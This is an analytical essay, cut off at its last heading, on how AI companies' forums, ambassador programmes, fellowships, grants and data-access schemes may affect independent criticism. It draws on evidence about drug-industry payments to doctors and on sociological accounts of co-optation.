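# AI companies' sponsored outside communities and their effect on independent criticism

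## What the programmes are and what is in dispute

The large AI companies run programmes for people who do not work for them. They host discussion forums, pay students to introduce their products on campus, fund university research and let a few outsiders study data that is not public. A sponsored community is the group of outsiders whom an AI company convenes, pays, trains or gives special access. Journalists and legislators also consult many of these people about whether AI companies are behaving well. Defenders of the programmes argue that outsiders need this help to examine the companies at all. Critics reply that people who rely on a company's help will be less critical of it.

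### Five kinds of programme

A forum brings outsiders together to talk with one another and with company staff. Anyone can watch the livestreams of the OpenAI Forum, which opened in 2023, but full membership requires demonstrated expertise and an invitation from a member or an employee. Meta's *Open Innovation AI Research Community* is a similar forum for professors, though the workshops Meta lists for it date from 2023 and 2024.

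Ambassador programmes are closer to marketing. The company recruits enthusiasts, usually students, to run events and show other people how to use its products. Google's recruitment notice for American campuses describes the job as "advocate for Google's AI products". However, promoters can also be researchers. One of the three tracks in Anthropic's *Supporting student builders* is for doctoral students and postdocs, who lead workshops on using Claude, the company's AI model, in science.

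A fellowship supports one person for a fixed period and usually includes some contact with the company's own researchers. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, is for outsiders working on the safety of advanced AI (OpenAI, 2026). The Microsoft Research Fellowship supports doctoral students, postdocs and faculty, and the money goes to their universities.

Research grants pay for a project, and the company may have little to do with the work after sending the money. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offers money for studies of users aged 13 to 17. *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI* (Johnson, 2026) announced $15 million from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, for think tanks and universities, including the Urban Institute and the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Some company grants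 are unrelated to scrutiny. For example, Meta's *Introducing AI Glasses Impact Grants to Advance Wearable Technology for Good* (2026) offers grants to organisations that use or build on its glasses.

The last kind is access to models or data. OpenAI gives researchers credits that pay for use of its models. In spring 2026 Anthropic went further and let three outside teams run their own studies on records of how people use Claude. The teams came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Meta's best-known scheme of this sort, the Meta Content Library, covers social media rather than AI. It gives non-profit researchers access to public posts from Facebook, Instagram and other services.

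| Kind | Example | What the company gives | What it asks in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | OpenAI Forum | Contact with other experts, events at OpenAI's offices | Relevant expertise and a real name |
| Forum | Meta research community | Workshops for professors | Feedback, and research that supports Meta's future models |
| Ambassador programme | Anthropic campus ambassadors, 2026–27 | $3,600 | A school year of clubs, discussions or workshops |
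| Ambassador programme | Google Student Ambassadors, autumn 2026 | Mentoring and "exclusive access" | Up to 15 hours a week; no conflicting job with another AI platform |
| Fellowship | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Stipend, computing support, a mentor | A paper, benchmark, dataset or similar |
| Fellowship | Microsoft Research Fellowship | $17,000 to $47,000, depending on region | Collaboration on a research challenge that Microsoft sets |
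| Research grant | OpenAI teen development grants | Up to $1 million per project | An interim update and a final report |
| Research grant | Google.org Digital Futures Fund | A share of $15 million | Work on the economy, infrastructure, or security and governance |
| Access | Anthropic usage-data pilot | Aggregated results from about 250,000 conversations per team | Review for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy |
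| Access | OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in credits | Compliance with the ordinary usage policies |

Companies also combine these. Under its Economic Research Exchange, OpenAI (2026) offers economists a $25,000 grant, a monthly payment for an assistant, and usage data under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI reviews the research before publication.

Outside the ambassador programmes, none of these terms requires anyone to promote the sponsor. If the other programmes affect criticism, they must do so less directly, by influencing what people choose to study, what they expect to happen next, or what they can see.

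### What counts as independent criticism

Independent criticism here means adverse public findings or arguments whose topic, content and publication the criticised company does not control. The source of funding does not matter, so a professor who takes the company's money still produces independent criticism if she picks her own question and publishes a damning answer without asking anyone's permission. The definition excludes private warnings, however useful, such as a forum member telling the company's engineers that their product is dangerous.

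Such criticism can aim at three different things. Suppose a company sells a medical chatbot.

- Model criticism is about how the system behaves. A university team tests the chatbot and finds that it misses signs of stroke more often in Swahili than in English.
- Conduct criticism is about what the company does. A researcher shows that managers knew about the Swahili problem for eight months and launched in Kenya anyway.
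- Policy criticism is about whether, or how, the industry should be allowed to proceed. A law professor argues that nobody should sell medical chatbots until a regulator has licensed them.

A programme can easily produce more of one kind of criticism and less of another, because the three kinds need different things. The Swahili study needs many queries to the model, which cost money, so free credits help. The researcher looking into the managers needs internal documents or employees willing to talk, which credits don't provide. The law professor needs no help from the company, but may find her argument awkward to publish if the company pays for half of her research centre.

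The sponsor's interests also differ across the three. A company that wants its chatbot to work has good commercial reasons to pay people to find the chatbot's faults, but much less reason to pay for an investigation of its managers or for arguments that it should not be allowed to operate.

The programmes can also shift criticism from companies' conduct to their models by taking up researchers' time, even if nobody becomes biased or afraid. A researcher who spends a year testing models has less time to examine lobbying records.

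Company programmes cover more than model behaviour. The OpenAI exchange invites work on market concentration and bargaining power, and Anthropic lists tax policy and the social safety net among the questions for its economic grants. These are real policy questions, but most of them concern how society should adjust to AI, and a person can answer them at length without asking whether the companies should slow down or stop.

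### The case for the programmes and the case against

The case for the programmes starts from the fact that the most advanced commercial systems are closed. Outsiders can type questions into a chatbot, but they cannot see what hundreds of millions of other people type, or what happens next. According to Anthropic, outsiders without a company's help can only read the analyses that companies publish, which often address the company's own questions, or use public collections of conversations, which lean towards casual use.

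Anthropic's pilot gave some evidence that the second option is poor. The outside teams first tested their questions on WildChat, a public dataset of conversations between people and AI systems. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when the teams applied them to Claude traffic. The Stanford team also found people delegating consequential tasks in over half of the Claude conversations it studied, which public data had not suggested. Earlier research had indicated that people mostly give AI low-stakes work and keep consequential tasks for themselves.

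Neither result is especially embarrassing for Anthropic, so they show only that access produces knowledge, not that it produces criticism. But much criticism depends on this kind of knowledge. If outsiders refuse the companies' help on principle, only the companies' own staff will study the data. A young researcher without a wealthy university's support may have no realistic way to do a study without a company grant.

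The argument against these programmes is that a researcher may soften her criticism of a company that controls something scarce she will want again, even if both act in good faith. No contract sets out how much criticism the company will tolerate, so she errs on the side of caution. She picks the question about accuracy over the one about lobbying, writes "limitations" where she might have written "failures", or sends her contact at the company a draft a little earlier than she has to. Nobody has told her to do this, and she may not notice that she is doing it. A contract that guarantees her freedom to publish, as Anthropic's did in the pilot, stops the company from vetoing her work, but she may still hold back because she wants to be in the next round.

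Dependence also makes it hard to check what the company provides. In the pilot, the researchers never saw a conversation. Claude sorted the conversations into categories, and Anthropic staff reviewed every category before passing the results on. This arrangement has sound privacy reasons, but it requires outsiders to trust the organisation they are supposed to be examining. Engadget's *Meta’s Content Library provides researchers with digital ‘clean room’ for data access* reports that Meta faced criticism in 2021 for allegedly sending researchers incomplete and inaccurate data.

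Both cases can be true of the same person, and even of the same paper. A researcher might be unable to write a paper without the company's support, yet write it more gently because of that support.

### Co-optation and key opinion leaders

Critics fear what sociologists call co-optation, which means bringing possible opponents into an organisation's own structures so that their opposition weakens. The classic account is Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The US federal government created the authority in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor region of the South. The authority was new to a region with strong local interests, and its leaders made it a principle to work through existing institutions.

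In farming, that meant the state agricultural colleges and their county agents, which had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby in which better-off farmers had the most influence. Selznick observed that the authority gained allies who might otherwise have fought it, but that its agricultural department adopted the colleges' outlook and its programmes came to favour established farmers over poor tenants. The department also worked against other federal agencies that the colleges disliked, and the authority backed away from a policy of keeping a wide belt of land around its reservoirs in public ownership.

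Selznick distinguished two forms of co-optation. In informal co-optation, the organisation gives outsiders real influence over its decisions and usually does not publicise it. In formal co-optation, it gives them a visible role, such as a seat on a committee or membership of a local association, but keeps making the decisions itself. The colleges were co-opted informally, while the ordinary farmers whom the authority organised into local associations were mostly co-opted formally.

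In Selznick's account, influence in Tennessee ran in both directions, which the everyday use of "co-opted" misses, and the authority doing the co-opting changed a great deal. An AI company that brings in its critics might likewise adopt some of their views. But the farm lobby could hurt the authority in Congress, and few AI researchers have anything like that power, so formal co-optation is likelier for a forum or an advisory group. *Power Plays*, a later re-examination of Selznick's study and the authority's early years, emphasises open conflict and domination.

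A second comparison is with key opinion leaders in medicine, who are respected doctors or scientists paid by drug companies to advise, speak or publish. Companies pay them because they have credibility with colleagues that the companies' own sales staff do not have.

### What it would mean for a programme to have an effect

A programme's effect on criticism is the difference between the criticism that appears and the criticism that would have appeared without the programme. Only the first can be observed. Social scientists routinely face this problem when they study cause and effect, but it matters more than usual here because the harm the critics describe is that some papers are never written.

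Companies and their defenders can often point to participants who have published unflattering work, but a count of such papers is weak evidence of a programme's effect on criticism. Suppose a company gives thirty researchers access to its data, and over two years they publish ten critical papers. Six of these needed the data, and the researchers would have written the other four anyway. Suppose also that, without the programme, they would have written eight more papers about the company's conduct, which they dropped because they were busy or cautious. Without the programme there would have been twelve critical papers, the four and the eight, so the programme reduced the total by two. If they had dropped only two papers, it would have increased the total by four, and the visible count would still be ten.

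The total also doesn't show how the papers' subjects changed. In the first version, the public gained six papers on models and lost eight on conduct. Whether that left the public worse off depends on what was in the papers.

Comparing participants with other researchers does not isolate a programme's effect on criticism, since the two groups differed before the programme began. If a company picks people who already like it, their criticism will be mild, and the programme will appear to have silenced them. If determined critics are the most eager to get access to the data, the programme will appear to have emboldened them. The programme may also affect the comparison group, because researchers who hope to apply next year may already be careful about what they say. But Anthropic published the aggregate data from its pilot, which people who never took part can use to criticise the company.

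Google scores proposals for its academic awards, so a better study could use those scores to compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost, two groups that should be much alike. Choosing winners by lottery among qualified applicants would allow an even cleaner comparison. Either design would need the company's cooperation, because the company holds the list of people it turned down. Both would miss any influence on people who never apply, and serious criticism of a company's conduct may be too rare for a few hundred applicants to produce enough to measure. Researchers in medicine have better data because American law makes drug companies disclose what they pay individual doctors, and researchers can compare those payments with what the doctors later prescribe.

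## What payments do to expert judgement: evidence from medicine

Medicine has the fullest record of what happens when companies pay outside experts. Lawsuits have put drug companies' internal plans into public archives, and since the mid-1990s researchers have published hundreds of studies of the industry's influence. These studies show fairly convincingly that payments change what doctors prescribe, though estimates of the size of the effect vary a lot. There is much less evidence on whether payments make doctors less willing to criticise the companies that pay them, which is the question that matters most for AI.

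### How a drug company builds a key opinion leader programme

The practice grew out of sociology. In the 1940s Paul Lazarsfeld of Columbia University coined the term "opinion leader" for someone whose views carry unusual weight with friends and colleagues. Pfizer later paid a Columbia team to study how doctors had adopted the antibiotic tetracycline, and the team advised it to use opinion leaders systematically. Sergio Sismondo, a philosopher who studies the drug industry, tells this story in *Possession* (2018) and writes that Pfizer found the advice so valuable that it paid the researchers not to publish it in medical journals.

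A drug company starts by finding out which doctors other doctors listen to. *Pharmaceutical industry use of key opinion leaders to market prescription opioids* (Gac, Tavares and colleagues, 2024) is based on 503 documents that became public through Oklahoma's lawsuit against opioid makers. In 2004 one of those makers, Janssen, asked 1,000 doctors who prescribed a lot of its fentanyl patch, Duragesic, who influenced them, and got 886 names. Janssen staff also sorted influential doctors into advocates, neutrals and opponents. According to a 2002 email, a neutral might consider himself a good friend of Janssen but never mention opioids in his talks, while an opponent might keep the company's sales representatives out of his department.

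Companies choose local speakers more crudely. Sales representatives nominate doctors they already visit, so companies often end up hiring their own customers. Some of these doctors have no particular influence until the company trains them and finds them an audience.

The next step is often a seat on an advisory board. Some boards do give advice. Bernisson and Sismondo's *Promoting opioids, a story about how to influence medical science and opinions* (2024) examined 876 contracts held by Mallinckrodt, which at one point sold nearly 40% of America's prescription opioids. At a 2013 meeting of pain specialists in Dallas, the organisers took detailed notes and got at least 12 ideas for articles. At a similar meeting in Orlando the next year, they wrote down almost nothing of use, apparently because they were there to tell the doctors things and get to know them. An industry consultant quoted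 in *Possession* described a company that ran the same board every quarter and left the minutes in a filing cabinet.

When companies do want advice, they may ask what to keep quiet about. In 2001 Janssen asked its board of pain experts whether to discuss Duragesic's potential for abuse. The experts answered with a "resounding and unanimous" no, saying that such discussion would be bad for patients and prescribers. They may well have believed this, but they said it in a private meeting, where nobody who disagreed could respond.

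Drug companies also pay doctors to give talks. In 2001 Wyeth offered Daniel Carlat, a psychiatrist in Massachusetts, $500 for an hour's lunchtime talk about an antidepressant at a local practice, or $750 if he had to drive an hour. It also offered him two nights in a Manhattan hotel for training, with a further fee. Researchers with a national reputation get $2,500 or more for an important talk. Mallinckrodt agreed to pay one contractor $677,110 for 175 speaker events in the last three months of 2011, or nearly $3,900 each.

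Doctors who give these promotional talks have almost no say in their content. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the US, treats the talks as advertising, so speakers must use the company's slides unaltered. Company lawyers check every word, and the speakers' training covers answers to likely audience questions.

Drug companies also arrange papers for experts to put their names to. In 2013 Mallinckrodt hired a medical communications firm to write six conference abstracts. Five already had titles, but none had an author. Bernisson and Sismondo found more than a hundred drafts of a single journal article in the archive. The project manager sent the first draft to the "authors" and asked them to check their sections and supply five questions for the appendix.

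Finally, the company checks whether paying the speaker raised prescriptions. Kimberly Elliott, a sales representative for 18 years, told the journalist Ray Moynihan that her employers routinely compared prescriptions before and after a talk, and did not invite back speakers who made no difference. Moynihan's *Key opinion leaders* (2008) also reports that her last employer had fired her, so she is not a neutral witness. However, her account is consistent with a study by the drug company Merck, which found that meetings led by doctors earned almost twice the return of meetings led by sales representatives. Managers have since become wary of such calculations, which could look like evidence of bribery. The medical director of the British industry's trade association told Moynihan that the fees were payment for work, and that speakers were free to talk about other medicines.

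Drug companies have a looser arrangement with prominent researchers, which is more like AI companies' research programmes than the lunchtime talks are. These researchers often present their own data, and the company needs them to look independent. Besides fees, it can offer them research funding, authorship and invitations to speak. One eminent psychiatrist, whom Sismondo calls Dr Kessel, accidentally saw a company's management plan for him, which listed who would meet him, the date and the expected result. He found this somewhat offensive. When he told an industry conference that he wanted companies to treat him as a partner, the managers in the audience responded by looking for a better word than "management".

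These plans also cover critics. InsiteResearch, a firm that helps drug companies work with opinion leaders, advised companies to involve as many experts as possible, "even if those activities are to neutralize a non-advocate". This advice makes co-optation a deliberate policy, but it comes from one firm's sales pitch and isn't evidence of how often companies tried this or whether it worked.

### Do experts with ties write kinder papers?

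In 1995 researchers reported that calcium-channel antagonists, a newer and more expensive type of blood pressure drug, seemed to carry a higher risk of heart attack than older drugs. A fierce argument followed in the medical journals. For *Conflict-of-Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists* (1998), Stelfox and colleagues collected articles on the dispute from March 1995 to September 1996 and classified each as supportive, neutral or critical. They asked the articles' authors about their finances. Among supportive authors, 96% had a financial relationship with a company that made the drugs, compared with 60% of neutral authors and 37% of critical ones.

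A dispute over the diabetes drug rosiglitazone gave researchers a second chance to study the link between payments and experts' opinions. A 2007 analysis had linked the drug to heart attacks, and doctors disagreed about whether to keep using it. *Association between industry affiliation and position on cardiovascular risk with rosiglitazone* (Wang, McCoy and colleagues, 2010) examined 202 articles on the question, by 180 different first authors. Two reviewers classified the views in the articles without knowing about the authors' finances. The team looked for industry ties in the articles themselves, in the authors' other publications within two years and on the internet. It counted research funding, employment, consulting, speaking fees, travel and shares.

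Of the 31 authors who thought the drug safe for the heart, 27 had ties to its maker, compared with 13 of the 65 who thought it dangerous. The same pattern appeared in letters, commentaries and editorials, where authors have the most freedom to say what they think. People with ties to the maker wrote 19 of the 21 favourable articles of this kind and 5 of the 35 unfavourable ones.

These numbers are easier to apply to AI if we start with who had ties and then look at what they wrote. Leaving aside the 84 neutral authors, 40 authors with ties to the maker took a side, and 27 of them defended the drug. Only 4 of the 56 authors without ties defended it. But a tie was far from a guarantee of silence, since the other 13 authors with ties, about a third of the 40, publicly said that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks.

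Of the 90 articles by people with financial ties, 21 did not mention those ties, and three of those 21 included a statement that there were no conflicts of interest.

Both disputes were about a single product, so they provide evidence on the medical equivalent of model criticism but no direct evidence on criticism of a company's conduct. Neither study could show that the money caused the opinions, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

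The largest body of evidence concerns drug trials rather than opinions. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, pooled 75 papers that compare company-sponsored studies with others. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. By the second figure, if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 67 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often, although only six papers looked at this. By the usual checks, their methods were no worse, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who was getting which treatment.

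The 34% can't be read as the effect of a grant on an independent professor, because drug companies and their contractors design most of the trials they sponsor, analyse the data and draft the articles. As Sismondo (2021) puts it in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, "Funding is rarely just funding". Companies can compare their drug with a weak rival, or choose a dose that makes their own look better. Trials with good results are also more likely to reach a journal. Much of the difference may therefore come from companies doing their own research and presenting it well, rather than from payments changing anyone's judgement.

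Sponsored trials might also be more favourable partly because companies back drugs that work, but that can't be the whole explanation. *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones*, a study of trials of rosiglitazone and its main competitor, found that a drug got less favourable results when a rival company paid for the trial. Results were also more likely to be favourable when the corresponding author had financial ties to the sponsor.

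### Meals, prescriptions and committee votes

American data on payments let researchers study ordinary doctors, most of whom never publish anything. The best-known study, *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong and colleagues, 2016), covered about 280,000 doctors. It linked companies' reports of payments in late 2013 to prescriptions under Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, focusing on four heavily promoted brand-name drugs. Nearly all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average.

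In a study by DeJong and colleagues, doctors who had received a single meal promoting one of the drugs studied prescribed it more, relative to alternatives, than doctors who had received none. The odds that they would choose the promoted drug were 18% higher for a cholesterol medicine and a little more than double for an antidepressant. Doctors who had received more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed the promoted drugs even more. The payment data covered five months and the prescription data a whole year, so some of the prescriptions came before the meals. The researchers described the result as an association.

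In *Are Financial Payments From the Pharmaceutical Industry Associated With Physician Prescribing?*, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 studies. In 30 of them, every analysis linked payments to more of the prescribing the company would want, and the other six had mixed results. These results are unusually consistent for social science. But most of the studies, like DeJong's, only compare doctors who took payments with doctors who didn't.

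Prescribing is very different from public criticism. The study that comes closest is Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014). Before deciding on a difficult drug, the FDA often asks a committee of outside experts to vote in public on questions such as whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Pham-Kanter analysed the votes and reported financial interests of 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011.

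Members whose only financial tie was to the company under review had odds of voting in the company's favour about 1.5 times those of members with no ties. For members who sat on that company's advisory board and no competitor's, the odds were about five times as high as for members with no ties. If a member without ties were equally likely to vote either way, a member with some exclusive tie to the company would vote for it about 60% of the time, and a member who sat only on its advisory board would do so about 83% of the time.

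However, members who had ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with no ties. One possible reason is that a doctor with several sponsors can risk displeasing one of them. Another is that companies compete for the most eminent experts, who would have been harder to influence anyway. The voting data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Do companies just pay doctors who already agree?

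All of these comparisons have the same selection problem as comparisons of people inside and outside an AI programme, because companies may be paying doctors who already like their products. Economists call this reverse causation, since the opinion leads to the payment.

The companies' own files show that the objection is at least partly right. Janssen was ranking doctors by friendliness in 2002. Cephalon, another opioid maker, divided them into "good eggs" and "bad eggs" and noted how much they prescribed. The doctors say they believed in the drugs first. Sismondo arranged interviews with 14 opinion leaders who had each received more than $100,000 from drug companies in a single year, and almost all of them insisted, unprompted, that they spoke only for products they believed in. One said his parents took many of the drugs he promoted. I see no reason to doubt that most were sincere.

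To find out whether payments change what doctors prescribe, researchers have to compare the same doctor before and after a payment. *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (Carey, Lieber and Miller, 2021) does this with payments from 2013 to 2015. Suppose Dr Adams, who already favours a drug, prescribes it 20 times a month and Dr Brown prescribes it 5 times, and the company buys lunch only for Dr Adams. A simple comparison of the two would attribute the difference of 15 to the lunch. The paper instead compares each doctor with her own earlier record. If Dr Adams goes from 20 to 21 after the lunch while Dr Brown stays at 5, it attributes one extra prescription a month to the lunch.

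One study found that doctors prescribed more of a drug in the months just after a payment for it. Before the payment, their prescribing had followed the same trend as that of unpaid doctors, so the companies do not seem to have been choosing doctors whose prescribing of the drug was already rising faster. Paid doctors shifted towards somewhat less effective drugs, but the change looked too small to matter clinically. When five major drugs lost their patents, doctors who had taken money from the makers switched their patients to cheap generics just as fast as other doctors did.

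Agha and Zeltzer (2022), in *Drug Diffusion through Peer Networks*, studied whether paying one doctor also changes what colleagues prescribe. They looked at anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots, and concentrated on the larger payments that companies make for speaking and consulting. After such a payment, both the paid doctor and colleagues who shared patients with that doctor prescribed more of the company's drug. They estimated that payments raised prescriptions of the promoted drugs by 23% over three years, and that about a quarter of the increase came through colleagues. Some of the extra prescriptions went to patients who had a medical reason not to take the drug, so good advice alone does not explain the increase.

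Selection and influence are therefore both real. The before-and-after studies can't separate the effect of the money from that of the sales pitch a doctor usually hears over a free lunch. They also measure prescriptions, and nobody seems to have tracked the same experts' published opinions before and after payment on a similar scale. It therefore remains unclear how much of the large gap in the rosiglitazone debate predated any payments.

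Payments could change what the public hears even if they never changed an expert's mind. A company that gives sympathetic experts training, audiences and research money makes them more prominent than equally able colleagues who disagree. The same can happen across a whole research field, as a later section explains.

### Why a small gift might matter

Reciprocity, the tendency to return a favour even when nobody asks for one back, is the usual explanation for how a $15 lunch could affect a doctor who earns several hundred thousand dollars a year. If this is right, a gift only has to create a feeling of goodwill or obligation, so it can have an effect even when it is too small to work as a bribe.

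*You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2017) tested how gifts affect decisions made on someone else's behalf. In its laboratory experiments, one participant chose between the products of two others for a fourth person, who bore the consequences. Sometimes one of the producers first gave the chooser a small gift. The gift carried no information about the product and the chooser had nothing further to gain, but choosers strongly favoured the giver's product at the fourth person's expense, even though they knew why they had received the gift. A doctor choosing a drug for a patient is in a similar position, as is a researcher evaluating an AI system for the public.

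But laboratory stakes are low, and the effect may not last. Gneezy and List (2006), in *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work*, hired people for short jobs, including entering data for a library, and surprised some with higher pay than agreed. Those workers put in more effort for the first few hours, but after that they worked no harder than the others.

A person can also be nice to a sponsor because she hopes for further payments, and that hope would not fade in an afternoon. Whether or not they felt grateful, Elliott's speakers had reason to think about the next invitation. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023), Adrian Hernandez of Duke University said that a scientist with valuable data may drift towards questions that would interest a future funder, and that this is much harder to track than the influence of a sponsor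 who has already paid.

### What carries over to AI

Reciprocity and hope of future support probably influence AI researchers too, since neither is peculiar to doctors. But the size of the effect in medicine is mostly not transferable, because the decisions are so different. A doctor makes thousands of prescribing decisions in private, and one extra prescription does her no harm. A researcher may publish a serious criticism of an AI company once in several years, under her own name. Public exposure might make her more careful to seem fair or more anxious about offending the company, and a 23% rise in prescriptions can't show which effect would be stronger.

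The Cochrane figures also apply poorly to AI fellowships and grants, because they largely reflect trials that companies ran themselves, while outsiders do the research under most of these AI programmes. Anthropic's usage-data pilot is a partial exception, since the company processed the data first. Ambassador programmes, rather than research grants, are the closest equivalent to the scripted lunchtime talk.

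AI companies also often provide support other than cash, such as credits for running experiments or access to data. Credits may feel less like a gift than cash does, because a researcher can spend them only on experiments. But the rosiglitazone study counted research support as a tie, and Sismondo's prominent researchers plainly valued it. Access to data could create more dependence than a speaking fee does, because any of a dozen drug companies can pay a cardiologist to give a talk, but only Anthropic can supply records of how people use Claude.

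Some financial ties do not appear on an individual's record. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has policed the finances of its scientific advisers but given less attention to patient and consumer members whose organisations take drug companies' money. An analyst at a think tank with a Google.org grant is in a similar position, since she may never have received a payment from Google herself.

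Pham-Kanter's study of committee votes suggests that exclusive ties deserve more suspicion than multiple ones. A researcher with credits from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can keep working if she loses any one of them, which may protect her criticism of a particular model or company. It is less likely to protect criticism of the industry as a whole. All her sponsors would dislike an argument that governments should halt the training of more powerful systems, for example. In the calcium-channel dispute, Stelfox and colleagues also counted ties to any drug company, whatever it made. All the supportive authors had such a tie, compared with 43% of the critics.

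## Ambassadors, forums and paid promoters

When OpenAI began recruiting students in autumn 2026 to teach classmates about its tools, the sociologist Deborah Lupton said it was copying the drug companies that paid doctors to promote their products. Her remark appeared in Times Higher Education, and *ЯКІ ЗАГРОЗИ НЕСЕ ПРОГРАМА СТУДЕНТСЬКИХ ЛІДЕРІВ ВІД OPENAI* (Коваленко, 2026) summarises the coverage in Ukrainian. The comparison fits the work reasonably well, but the programmes could be very effective marketing and still silence almost nobody, because most students who take these jobs would probably never have published criticism of an AI company.

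### What ambassadors do

OpenAI runs its *Student Collective* scheme in eight countries from September 2026 to June 2027. Two undergraduates on each campus hold four workshops a semester and a weekly session where students build things with ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The work takes four to six hours a week. In return, the undergraduates get a stipend, a ChatGPT subscription, Codex credits, branded merchandise and an invitation to the company's headquarters in San Francisco.

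Anthropic pays its campus ambassadors $3,600 for the same ten months and runs the programme with help from an outside agency. An ambassador who worked OpenAI's hours for 30 weeks would earn between $20 and $30 an hour, which is decent pay for a campus job but far less than drug companies pay doctors for a talk. Undergraduates lead a Claude Builder Club, which holds hackathons and gives members free credits. Master's students host discussions of AI's effects on society, which could easily turn to criticism of Anthropic, although Anthropic pays the person who chooses the topics.

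Shreyash Ranjan, one of Anthropic's first two ambassadors at the University of Pittsburgh, told the student newspaper, The Pitt News, that the company's mission was "just to promote the use of Claude". He and his colleague Eden Brunner first attracted students with free access to a paid version of Claude. Once the university had its own agreement with Anthropic, they focused on getting students to use Claude. One club member recalled that the early meetings were largely about why Claude was so good, while later ones included more testing and experimenting.

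Anthropic's ambassadors represent Claude to faculty departments as well as student organisations, according to Marketing Brew's *On campuses, GenAI companies brand themselves as academic friends, not foes*. This resembles a drug company's sales visit more than a hackathon does, because professors decide whether their students may use AI and may influence what the university buys. Greg Feingold, who oversees Anthropic's community programmes, said that discussing possible harms to education is a big part of the company's events. For example, it held a roundtable on the subject with staff and students at the London School of Economics. Professors can raise real objections at such a meeting, though the company they are criticising is hosting it.

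Off campus, Anthropic has more than 200 volunteers who lead local groups of software developers. Anthropic's *Claude Community Ambassadors* offers them no direct payment, but they get monthly credits for using Claude, money for events, early access to unreleased features and a private online space shared with company staff. Each must run at least one workshop, hackathon or similar event every quarter. Anthropic supplies ready-made material but lets ambassadors choose the format and content, so these events are much less controlled than a drug-company talk.

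Anthropic says it wants "honest voices" for this role and adds, "You also tell us when something doesn't work". That invites complaints, but only to the company. Ambassadors also sign an agreement, and the programme's page doesn't give its terms, so applicants can't tell from the page whether it limits what they may say in public.

Anthropic generally won't accept a community ambassador who already represents a direct competitor. Google and Perplexity, an AI search company, have both recruited student promoters, and Google's scheme rules out a conflicting job with another AI platform. These conditions are ordinary in marketing, but they give each ambassador a single sponsor. In Pham-Kanter's study of drug approvals, that kind of tie was associated with favourable votes.

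### The OpenAI Forum

The OpenAI Forum has changed a good deal since it opened in 2023. In early 2024, VentureBeat reported that anyone could apply, that OpenAI screened applicants and that members had to give an hour each quarter. OpenAI also offered some members paid work, such as testing models, writing test questions and helping the team that prepares for severe risks. VentureBeat thought the forum looked like a fan club. Full members now need an invitation, and OpenAI no longer lists the time commitment or the paid work among its terms.

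The paid work was probably the most useful part of the Forum for safety. A chemist who found that a model would explain how to make a nerve agent could tell the people able to fix it, although a private warning from a contractor is not independent criticism.

OpenAI organises the events, and its employees often host them. The employee who introduced the speakers at *Using AI to Protect Children Online* has the title "Forum Community Architect". Outside guests bring their own subjects, but OpenAI decides whom to invite.

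OpenAI lists 30 events from 9 July to 10 December 2026. None has a title that announces criticism of OpenAI or a named speaker known mainly for criticising the company. At least half demonstrate what people do with AI, such as detecting wildfires, running a one-person business or monitoring endangered animals. Five are about dangers, including child exploitation and biological threats, but their titles mostly present AI as part of the remedy.

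The count is rough. It covers all 30 titles but only about a third of the speaker lists, so a critic may have spoken at one of the other events. Titles can also mislead. The speaker at OpenAI's *Artists and AI* (2026), which sounds like another demonstration, was a doctoral student who studies how AI changes creative jobs, and the planned discussion included the risk of "flattening creative voices".

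A looser rule might also count speakers from groups that campaign for stricter treatment of technology companies. That would probably add one event, on responsible AI for teenagers. OpenAI lists Kate Ruane as a speaker, along with its own head of global affairs, Chris Lehane. Ruane has worked for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group.

The Forum's earlier programme included more research. The 107 other events that OpenAI lists between July 2023 and June 2026 include sessions on testing models for dangerous behaviour, governing AI agents and giving the public a say in how AI behaves. An event in August 2023 took its title from a paper by Santurkar and colleagues, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, which found that the opinions in several models' answers, including those of OpenAI's models, matched those of some American groups much better than others. OpenAI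 thus gave an audience to criticism of its models, but nothing in the titles suggests a similar session on its conduct. By 2025 the programme had more about customers, and the San Antonio Spurs, a basketball team, appear in the titles of four events.

A Forum interview from June 2026 gives a better idea of how the Forum treats outside speakers. Lehane questioned Bruce Reed, who leads AI safety work at Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that has been an OpenAI partner since 2024. In OpenAI's *A Conversation with Common Sense Media's Bruce Reed about Youth Safety* (2026), Reed raised several concerns about AI. He said that parents his group had surveyed opposed AI in schools by about 60 to 40, and warned against designing AI to hold children's attention for as long as possible. He also wanted AI products to be tested before young people use them.

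But Lehane asked about AI and children in general terms, and Reed answered the same way. According to the transcript, neither mentioned the lawsuits by families who blame ChatGPT for a child's suicide. The two have known each other since about 1992, and near the end Reed suggested "Napoleon" as a nickname for Lehane. Reed was free to criticise OpenAI elsewhere, but an audience that saw only this event would have heard some polite policy criticism and nothing about what the company had done.

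### Paid creators and the disclosure rule

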